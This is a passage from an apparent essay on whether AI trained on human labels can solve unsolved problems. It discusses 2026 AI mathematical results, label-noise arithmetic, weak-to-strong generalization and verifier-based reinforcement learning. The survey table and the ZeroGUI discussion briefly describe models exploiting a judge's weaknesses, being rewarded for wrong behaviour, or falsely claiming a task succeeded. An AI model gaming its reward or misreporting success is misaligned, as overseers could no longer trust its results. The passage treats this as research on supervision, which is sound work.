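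Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that, according to Anthropic, an internal version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the formal proof, while the company's researchers helped with the presentation. The paper lists no human author.

Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP uses mostly old techniques. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Mathematicians have used this technique since the nineteenth century. The best-known human programme for the problem, Geometric Complexity Theory, relied on algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. Experts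 had known about diagonalization for as long as the problem had existed but missed this way of using it.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports another result posted the same day. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. The method takes time proportional to the network's size and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had wanted for decades. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked and simplified its work.

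### An answer against the field's assumption

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, which most specialists already believed, but it disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which researchers had been building on.

The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition looks like "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Many later results showed that if this hypothesis is true, some other problem is hard too. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident of several such assumptions, including a stronger version of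 this one, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, which also disproved the stronger version. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the proof, an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows like n · log log n / √(log n). This eventually falls below cn for every c above zero. Other researchers soon wrote simpler versions of the proof.

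This bears on the worry that a trained model can only repeat what people put into it. The closest thing to a label was the field's mistaken working assumption that the hypothesis was true. If OpenAI's model had only repeated that view from its training text, it would probably have made the same mistake.

### Ciphers

People did not need to be research mathematicians to decode old letters with AI. In *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), the news agency AFP reported that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped people solve most of the list in about a month.

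Enthusiasts and historians had already collected these ciphers and marked them as unsolved. They had the enciphered text, and in a case like Church's they also knew roughly when it was written and for whom. They lacked the plaintext, which AI helped to recover.

These readings deserve more belief than the Tamil reading of the Indus seals because their texts are long enough to rule out most other readings. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s why length matters. The simplest kind of cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, keys. Very few strings of letters make sense in any language, and the proportion shrinks with every letter added. For English, after about 30 letters, usually only one key still gives a sensible text. Harder ciphers need longer texts, but the reasoning is the same. An Indus inscription is far too short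 to narrow down the readings in this way.

### Problems nobody had noticed

Finding a security flaw in a program, unlike solving a cipher from a list of unsolved ones, usually means noticing a problem that nobody knew about. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before, which suggests that the additional flaws are not mostly trivial.

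Some of the flaws were in the software that mathematicians use to check proofs. In Lean, every proof must pass a small program called the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says that for years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. Then AI models became very good at finding bugs, and for a short time many more turned up in the kernel and in other proof checkers that careful people had relied on. Breitner responded by writing a new checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability, and the Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof.

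People also used AI to find mistakes in a human proof. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the same hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note that several people had contacted him about problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

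The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reported a potentially more serious discovery. Each company said that, while testing unreleased models, it had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The news site The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

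People trust an encryption method largely because many capable specialists have tried and failed to break it. This is sensible, and often there is nothing better to rely on. But it means taking their failure as evidence that the method has no weaknesses, and specialists had missed weaknesses in at least these cases.

### Who finds the problem

Whether AI "found" these problems depends on how much the person instructing it had already decided. Suppose a programmer tells a model to look for security flaws in a web browser, and it returns one that nobody had suspected. The programmer chose the browser and decided that security flaws matter, but the model found this particular flaw. The programmer can also test many such finds by running the browser and checking whether the flaw has the predicted effect.

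Something similar may be true of the cryptographic weaknesses. Cryptographers ask whether someone could break each encryption method, so the general question was old. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone told the models to examine those particular algorithms.

In *Problem Learning* (2021), the computer scientist Yongfeng Zhang argued that machines were still limited to problems that people had defined. He divided a machine-learning project into six parts: the problem, the data representation, the model, the loss function, the method of adjusting the model, and the measure of success. Researchers had partly automated the other five, but experts still chose and formulated the problem by hand. Zhang wanted machines to learn to do this too, for example by examining their own failures, exploring their surroundings, or combining and generalising problems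 they already had.

Zhang recognised that a machine with a new problem would also need a way to evaluate solutions to it, and he proposed that machines learn this too. But if one system chooses both the problem and the measure of success, a high score is little evidence that it has done anything worthwhile. Zhang also wanted to exclude unethical problems, such as predicting someone's sexual orientation, so even his plan leaves some of the choice of problems to people.

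An episode from August 2026 comes closer to what he had in mind. Jarred Sumner, a member of staff at Anthropic, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which Anthropic describes as unexpected. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Claude answered a different question from the one Sumner had asked, but it was a neighbouring problem, and mathematicians had long been trying to improve that figure.

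Even specialists can overlook an obvious question. The time it takes to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows like a power of n. The school method gives n³, and in October OpenAI got the power down to about 2.25. Bill Gasarch, who writes the *Computational Complexity* blog with Fortnow, expected that either somebody would soon improve on 2.25 or a long wait would make him suspect it was the best possible. In the blog's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he admits it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it the best possible. OpenAI did so in November, for computations built from additions and multiplications. Researchers had been proving weaker limits of this kind for decades, so the question was not new to the field.

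Solving a large problem also involves posing many small ones. A proof of 17 million lines contains many intermediate claims, and a person or a program had to think of each one before proving it. Claude's chain of length √X began as a proposal about what to try. In this sense, AI already finds problems all the time while pursuing goals that people set. The public cases from 2026 include no clear example of a model raising, unprompted, a new kind of question that people later considered important.

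### What a sceptic can press

A sceptic can accept all these results and still point out how much people contributed to them, as with the recent records for elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution, where x = 1.29, and repeating such constructions gives infinitely many. All the solutions come from that one starting point, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

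Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. People had already asked the question, invented the method and decided what would count as a record.

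AI's use of human techniques is a weaker objection than it may seem, because most human proofs also combine techniques that someone else invented. It is a better reason not to extrapolate from AI's successes, since some problems may need a new idea. Fortnow thinks P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, is one of them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says it needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. He also says that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and that he failed to imagine it would be finding proofs itself within five years.

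Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, its model had solved under 10% of the problems it was working on. The solved problems may have been easier than they looked, and nobody could have said beforehand which ones they would be. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the Riemann hypothesis answers the suspicion that AI has solved only easy problems, since people had named it for decades as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters expected one in 2035. This is a good reply about the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't help a scientist who has one particular problem to solve and no way of knowing whether it is among the few that the model can solve.

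The sceptic's best point, though, is that some answers are harder to check than others. Lean can verify a proof, anyone with a computer can confirm that a curve has 32 independent solutions, and a reader can check whether a deciphered letter makes sense throughout. Yudkowsky himself expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". It is harder to test a drug that might prevent dementia forty years later, or a housing policy whose aims are in dispute. Neuroskeptic (2026), a neuroscientist who works with experiments and data, raises the same issue in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, asking what a revolution in mathematical proof means for people like him.

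### Which of the five steps fail

These cases don't refute the first two steps of the argument. Supervised learning does move a model towards answers that people have marked as correct, and nobody can mark a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct before one exists.

Step 3, that a model cannot be trained toward an unknown solution, may be true in a narrow sense, since nobody could have trained Claude on that proof. But the training claim also assumes that a trained model cannot produce a solution nobody knows yet, which is false. Marcus's objection doesn't change this, because Alpöge had no proof either, and for VP ≠ VNP the people at Anthropic mainly helped with the presentation.

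Step 4 is also false as a general claim, because people could tell within a day that the Riemann proof is right. Step 5 fails too, since the people who certified the proof had not solved the problem first and could not yet follow the solution. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge's original figure of 250,000 was a joke.

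Step 4 remains unrefuted where no such check exists, as with the Indus script. A defender of the five-step argument could concede mathematics, software and ciphers and apply it only to questions that lack such a check. This claim is much narrower than the original, but it still covers ethics, much of public policy and the alignment research that worried Wentworth.

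## Whether a learner can be better than the answers it was trained on

The AI proofs of 2026 reached answers that nobody had marked in advance, but they don't show how training could have helped. Step 3 of the five-step argument is that training can't aim at a solution when nobody can mark the correct answer. Researchers have tested two ideas that could make this step plausible, and neither holds in general. One is that labels have to come from people who can do the task, and the other is that a model can never be more accurate than its labels.

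### Labels that come from the world

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease, and they did not expect the photographs to reveal a patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, paired with facts such as age and sex. They then tested the networks on photographs from two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. For sex, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97 in both groups. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, chosen at random, the network gives the man's the higher score for "male" 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

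AUC and accuracy are different measures, so an AUC of 0.97 does not mean 97% accuracy. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% for a network that doctors had trained without writing code. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on photographs from a London eye hospital, which used a different camera and saw many more diseased eyes. Most of the drop came from patients with disease at the centre of the retina, for whom accuracy was 69.4%. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) got an AUC of 0.80 on photographs of a mixed group of clinic patients.

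Recording these labels required no knowledge of retinas. UK Biobank, the health study that supplied Korot's training photographs, took each person's sex from a central registry, and some participants later updated it. For one test photograph, the recorded sex differed from the patient's genetic sex, and the network's answer matched the genetic sex but was scored as an error. The model was arguably right where its label was wrong, though a single case may well be luck.

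Ophthalmologists can't do the task. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 of them pairs of photographs and asked which of the two was the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. If the ophthalmologists had labelled the training photographs by eye, the network would have had almost nothing to learn from. The network reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets when the researchers trained it on the true labels, but stayed at chance when they trained it on shuffled ones.

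They then examined which parts of the photographs influenced the network, listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes, and measured them in 100 new photographs. Nine of the differences showed up, and five of those held in another 400 photographs: men's blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice with these features, which the network had found without being taught them, the ophthalmologists were right 65.9% of the time. The five features are probably only part of what the best networks use, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the specific features as elusive.

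*Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that supervised learning can find only what human experts have defined beforehand. This is true of the outputs. A network that can answer only "male" or "female" cannot identify a new disease, and a model trained on the diagnoses of 1975 could not have diagnosed AIDS. But it isn't true of the evidence the network uses, since no expert had programmed it to measure blood vessels.

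The networks might also have found a shortcut, like the one in the story about tanks and cloudy weather. If men and women in the training set had different diseases, for example, a network could tell them apart by the disease, so Delavari's group left out diseased eyes. A later study of eyes damaged by diabetes, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of the disease and long-term blood sugar, and still got an AUC of 0.75. Matching removes only the differences that researchers thought to measure, but it makes the simplest shortcuts unlikely.

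Some labels can be obtained by waiting. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict which people would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years of the photograph. Nobody knew the answers when the photographs were taken, but the medical records contained them five years later. The network's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator, though neither figure is precise because the test group had only 150 events. For long-term blood sugar, the network did little better than guessing the average for everyone despite having correct labels, as can happen when the photograph contains little information about the answer.

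The Indus script has no registry of correct readings, and waiting five years won't produce one. Anyone who wanted to train a model on the inscriptions themselves would have to use people's guesses as labels, many of which would be wrong.

### Mistakes at random

Wrong labels do surprisingly little harm if the mistakes are random. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photo shows a cat, and suppose that chance flips a fraction e of the labels, regardless of what is in the photo. Let R be a model's true error, the fraction of photos it gets wrong. The model disagrees with a label in two situations:

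- The model is right and the label is flipped, which happens in (1 − R)e of cases.
- The model is wrong and the label is correct, which happens in R(1 − e) of cases.

If both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two possible answers. Adding the two cases gives a disagreement rate of

e + (1 − 2e)R.

When e is below 1/2, 1 − 2e is positive, so the disagreement rate rises with R. The model that agrees best with the labels is therefore also the most accurate.

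With e = 0.3, the disagreement rate is 0.3 + 0.4R. A perfect model agrees with only 70% of the labels, and a model that gets 10% of photos wrong agrees with 66%. A model that is as accurate as the labels, but makes its mistakes independently of theirs, agrees with 58%. A low score against noisy labels may therefore come from a very good model. Anyone who knows e can calculate a model's true error from its disagreement rate. For example, a model that disagrees with 34% of the labels has a true error of (0.34 − 0.3)/0.4, or 10%.

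At e = 1/2, every model disagrees with the labels 50% of the time, so the labels are useless. Above 1/2, the model that best matches the labels is always wrong.

This calculation applies to new labels. A large network can memorise all the labels in its training set, including the flipped ones, which is one reason developers check it on other examples and often stop training early. Training on noisy labels also takes more of them. Noise shrinks the difference in score between a better and a worse model to 1 − 2e times its size, and sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so telling the two models apart takes at least 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or about six times as many at e = 0.3 and 100 times as many at e = 0.45.

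Voting has the same effect on a small scale. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. With eleven such judges, it would be right about 92% of the time. A network that learns from many similar photos can average out mistakes in the labels in much the same way, even if one person supplied them all.

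*Who Said What* (2017) tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The researchers changed some of the labels to a wrong digit once, before training, so that the network couldn't average out the errors by seeing the same image with different labels. With correct labels, the best network misclassified 1.01% of the test images. The error rate rose to 2.29% when half the training labels were wrong, and to 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

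A network can learn from labels that are wrong four times out of five because the correct label can still be more common than any single wrong one. With ten digits, the correct label appears 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong ones only about 9%. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) went further and trained networks on digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. *Who Said What* concludes that a teacher's accuracy does not limit a network's performance, "provided the teacher's errors are random".

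### Mistakes with a pattern

If an annotator labels every fox as a cat and everything else correctly, and 5% of the photos show foxes, a perfect model would match only 95% of the labels. A model that also calls foxes cats would match all of them, so training favours it, and more photos labelled by the same annotator only strengthen this effect. Taking the majority answer of three annotators doesn't help either if all three learned to call foxes cats from the same book.

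The formula above assumes the same flip rate e for every photo, so it doesn't apply here. If the rate differs between kinds of photo, the model that best matches the labels gives each kind its most common label. So a model can correct mistakes about foxes as long as most foxes have the correct label. Given enough photos, it can learn to label foxes correctly from an annotator who gets 40% of them wrong. But if the annotator gets 60% wrong, the model learns to get them all wrong, which makes it worse on foxes than the annotator.

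The error rate of the labels therefore doesn't determine how good a model trained on them can be. Take two sets of labels, each wrong 30% of the time. If the mistakes are spread evenly at random, a model can in principle become perfect. If instead every night-time photo is labelled wrong and every other photo is labelled correctly, the model that best matches the labels is also wrong 30% of the time. If the same people also labelled the test set, this second model would score 100% and the perfect one only 70%. Benchmarks with faulty answer keys have the same problem.

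Experiments with less extreme patterns are somewhat reassuring. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* also directed wrong labels towards particular digits, and it made little difference to the results whether these were digits that networks commonly confuse or digits picked at random. A pattern matters when it is strong enough to make a wrong answer outnumber the right one on some recognisable kind of case.

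This is likely to happen with unsolved problems, because the people working on one have usually read the same books and share the same assumptions. Complexity theorists were still building on the exponential-time hypothesis when OpenAI disproved it in October 2026, as the *Computational Complexity* blog reported. Asking more of them to label the hypothesis true or false would probably have produced more of the same wrong label. Step 3 is strongest here, because if human judgement is the only source of labels and tends toward the wrong answer, ordinary supervised learning trains the model toward that mistake.

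### Weak teachers and strong students

A model may know more than its labels contain, though, if it learned something useful before seeing them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an early study from OpenAI, tested whether a stronger model can do better than the weaker supervisor that labels its training data. They were interested in how people could supervise models much more capable than themselves. Since such models did not exist, they used a small model in place of the person. The experiment has three parts:

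1. Train a small model on correct answers, and use its predictions on new questions as weak labels.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The researchers' measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the score from the third part. A result of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had seen the correct answers.

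*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) gives a typical example, in which models judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. A teacher with 1.8 billion parameters is right 83.8% of the time. A student with 14 billion parameters is right 88.1% of the time when trained on the teacher's labels, and 93.4% when trained on correct labels. The student trained on the teacher's labels therefore closes (88.1 − 83.8)/(93.4 − 83.8), or about 45%, of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on correct labels.

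In the 2023 experiments, a GPT-4-level student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but much less when predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people would prefer. Burns and colleagues explained the successes by suggesting that a large model has already learned many distinctions from its training text, including the one the teacher is trying to make, so the weak labels mainly show it which distinction to use. They did not think averaging could explain the successes, because a weak model's mistakes are much harder to overcome than random ones.

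The student may instead learn to predict the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. One remedy they tried was to mix the student's own judgment into the training target. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct, while the student judges it incorrect. If the two count equally, the new target is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0%, or 30%, so training no longer pushes the student to switch its judgment to "correct". With this method, students on language tasks recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

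Later results show that this was partly luck. When Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to teach the 14-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, the teacher was right 64.9% of the time and the ceiling was 89.9%. Plain training recovered only 4% of the gap. The mixing method left the student at 62.2%, below its own teacher, for a recovery of minus 11%. The method makes the student more confident in its own predictions, which is harmful when they are wrong.

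Lang and colleagues therefore trained the student to estimate whether it would answer a given question correctly. When the estimate was high, they used the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise they used the teacher's label, blended with the labels of similar questions. This raised the recovery from 45% to 71% on the science questions, but only to 15% on the yes-or-no questions with GPT-2 as the teacher. The method again requires correct answers, because the student learns to make its estimates from questions whose answers are known. These questions can come from another subject, which makes the method more useful, but somebody must already have answered them.

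Theoretical work helps explain why the results vary so much. According to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the student's gain over its teacher roughly equals how much it disagrees with the teacher. This is at least partly arithmetic, since a student can't correct the teacher's mistake without disagreeing with it. But disagreement helps only when the student is right, and in the yes-or-no experiment it often wasn't. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports the idea that weak labels bring out features the student has already learned, though only for a simple kind of network. It also finds that the training it studied can make the student forget things unrelated to the labels, though other training methods could probably avoid this.

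Patterned mistakes are the hardest part here too. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A weak teacher may rely too much on the background. In the paper's model, a student with enough photos always improves on its teacher if the share of animals in unusual places is the same in the teacher's training photos and the photos it labels for the student. The improvement shrinks as the two shares move apart, and the student may then fail to improve however many photos the teacher labels. In the paper's experiments, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped considerably.

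*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers a student that starts with one bias and learns from a teacher with another. Combining their predictions generally doesn't lead to the truth, even with unlimited data. With the training method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), students improved more when the teacher was close to them in size. That is discouraging for the prospect of people teaching systems far beyond their own level, although larger students also made better use of their teachers' labels.

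Burns and colleagues themselves pointed out the most serious limitation for unsolved problems. GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which already included examples of people performing these tasks well. The weak labels brought out an ability whose traces were in that text. Nobody has written the correct reading of an Indus seal, so a model can't have learned it that way. It might have worked out something equivalent from other languages and scripts, but the experiments don't test this. The experiments also needed correct answers to measure the ceiling. Without those answers, nobody can calculate the performance gap recovered on an unsolved problem, and it is hard to tell whether a student that disagrees with its teacher has surpassed it.

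### Scores in place of answers

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for the missing answers by scoring whatever the model tries. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (August 2026), describes a common version for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. It then makes the attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

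Suppose two of eight attempts at writing a program pass all the tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. Someone has to write the tests for this, but not the correct program.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. So a score can define success on an unsolved problem without helping the model reach it, because the model never gets close enough to earn a point. Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves, and they hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones.

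Self-play provides such problems automatically. A program that plays chess against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it keeps winning some games and losing others, however good it becomes. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way from the rules alone and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. No person played well enough to have labelled AlphaZero's best moves.

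Yang and colleagues arrange these methods on a ladder, according to how much people still have to contribute while the model is learning.

| Level | Where feedback or tasks come from | What people still supply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer, preference or test for each task | Every one of these targets | People can't keep up as tasks get harder |
| L1 | A reusable judge that applies human standards | The ratings or criteria behind the judge | The model exploits the judge's weaknesses |
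| L2 | Running a program, checking a formal proof, the result of a game, or agreement among the model's own answers | Most of the tasks and environments | Incomplete rules reward the wrong behaviour, or shared mistakes grow stronger |
| L3 | Tasks that the system generates or selects as it learns | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions | Tasks are invalid, too easy, too hard or too similar |
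| L4 | Feedback, tasks and model that all develop together | Purpose, safety limits and independent oversight | The parts adapt to one another while real performance stalls |

Yang and colleagues classify automatic marking as L0, the lowest level, when a program compares a model's answer with one that a person supplied, because every new problem needs a new answer. A supplied answer can also be used to score individual steps of a solution. In a method called Math-Shepherd, a model tries to complete a partial solution several times, and the latest step's score is the proportion of attempts that reach the known answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Nobody judges the step itself, but the score still depends on somebody having solved the problem.

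A formal proof checker is different, because it can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. A model can therefore be trained on unsolved mathematical problems without anyone marking its answers, so step 3 fails as a general claim. It fails for the same reason in games and, where the tests are good enough, in programming.

Rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer also needs no outside answer, but it is much less reliable, because the model can make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. Training will then push it towards being wrong every time. Rewarding confidence has the same weakness, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

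A judge that looks at the results is better, provided that the model can't persuade it that a failed task succeeded. Yang and colleagues describe ZeroGUI, a system for training models to use computers, in which a second model judges from screenshots whether a task has succeeded. The judge ignores the trained model's claim of success, and the system gives a reward only if repeated judgements are unanimous. This removes some false successes, but not those caused by a mistake the judge makes every time.

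### What people still supply

A defender of the five-step argument may reply that people are still part of the process, because they chose the game, wrote the tests and decided that sex was worth recording. Lao (2026), in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, argues that human supervision also enters through data that has no labels. Most pictures of tigers in a web search show the whole animal in the middle of the frame, in a familiar pose, and pictures of cups tend to have the handle on the right. A photographer chose what to point the camera at, and somebody else decided which pictures to keep, so a network that learns to pick out objects from such pictures is partly learning from those choices.

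As evidence, Lao points to a family of networks that learn from images without labels. They got better at recognising objects as researchers added more pictures that each centred on an object, and worse when the pictures were more varied. He also read 287 computer-vision papers published between 2020 and 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title, and found that they increasingly relied on networks others had already trained. He concludes that researchers should say where their methods' assumptions come from. He accepts that some come from geometry, motion and physics, which don't depend on who took the pictures.

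This is a good reason to be sceptical when a company says a system learned "without human supervision". It doesn't make step 3 correct, because people can choose what to photograph without knowing the answer. The people who designed chess didn't know AlphaZero's moves, and the people who wrote Lean had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Makrehchi (2025) asks in *Reverse Supervision at Scale* whether enough computing power could make human labels unnecessary. Suppose a researcher has a few labelled photos and n unlabelled ones. A computer could try every way of labelling the unlabelled photos, train a model on each, and keep the model that does best on the labelled photos. With two possible labels per photo, it would have to try 2ⁿ labellings. For 300 photos that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer a million times faster could handle only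 about 20 more photos in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Even an ideal quantum computer, which would need about 2^(n/2) steps, could only double the number of photos.

Makrehchi concludes that machine learning will still need people to state the objective, define the categories and label a few representative examples. The arithmetic is correct, but hardly anyone trains models this way. Like Yudkowsky's count of possible divisions, the arithmetic leaves out inductive bias. A network that has learned to recognise ears and whiskers can rule out most labellings at once. Makrehchi grants that such prior knowledge makes a difference, and that the initial input could be "human-grade" without coming from a person.

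The argument is correct only in that training needs some information about which answers are wanted. This is a weaker requirement than having the answers, and the information can come from a registry, a rulebook or a proof checker. For the Indus script, people could state the goal and provide examples from scripts they have already deciphered. They could also reward readings that produce names fitting the seals, as Raj's method did. But the same method also produced a Japanese reading, so a model trained on that reward could keep improving its score without getting closer to the correct reading of the seals.

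## Whether people can recognise a solution they could not have found

Step 4 of the five-step argument is that nobody can tell whether a model's answer is right. This is false for formal proofs but may be true for readings of the Indus seals. Behind the step is a very old doubt about whether anyone can recognise an answer they didn't already have.

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, written around 385 BC, Meno, a visitor to Athens, tries to define virtue and fails. Socrates doesn't know what virtue is either, and suggests they look for a definition together. Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they came across it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma: people who know something don't need to search for it, and people who don't know it can't, because they don't know what to search for.

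Plato answers that the soul learned everything before birth, so what people call learning is recollection. To demonstrate this, Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of 2 feet, which has an area of 4 square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy guesses 4 feet, which gives an area of 16, and then 3 feet, which gives 9. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains half of each original square, or 2 square feet from each, so its area is 8 square feet. The boy sees that the diagonal is the side he was looking for.

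A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve an earlier life, is that the boy knew from the start that he wanted a square with an area of 8 square feet. This description let him reject sides of 4 feet and 3 feet before he had the answer, and accept the diagonal when he saw it. The same point follows from McCarthy's distinction between a problem and a method of solving it.

The simpler answer works for the square but not for virtue, because Socrates and Meno have no agreed description of virtue to test their definitions against. They never find a satisfactory definition.

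### Multiplying and factoring

With a clear description, checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. The number 8051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Someone looking for them by hand might try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who already has the answer needs only one multiplication:

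83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

How long finding the factors of 8051 takes depends on the method. Anyone who notices that 8051 equals 90² − 7² gets 83 and 97 at once, because a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b).

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can confirm in a split second that they multiply to a given number, but finding them from that number is practically impossible. Much of the internet's security depends on this difference, although nobody has proved that there is no quick way to find the primes.

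When checks are this quick, an unreliable source of answers can still be useful. If a model proposes the right factors once in a hundred attempts, and each attempt takes a second to generate and check, its user will have the answer in under two minutes on average.

### What a proof checker certifies

Most mathematical claims can't be confirmed by a single multiplication, but checking a formal proof is almost as routine. Each line must follow from axioms or earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, such as the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. A program can check each line against these rules without using the proof's overall strategy.

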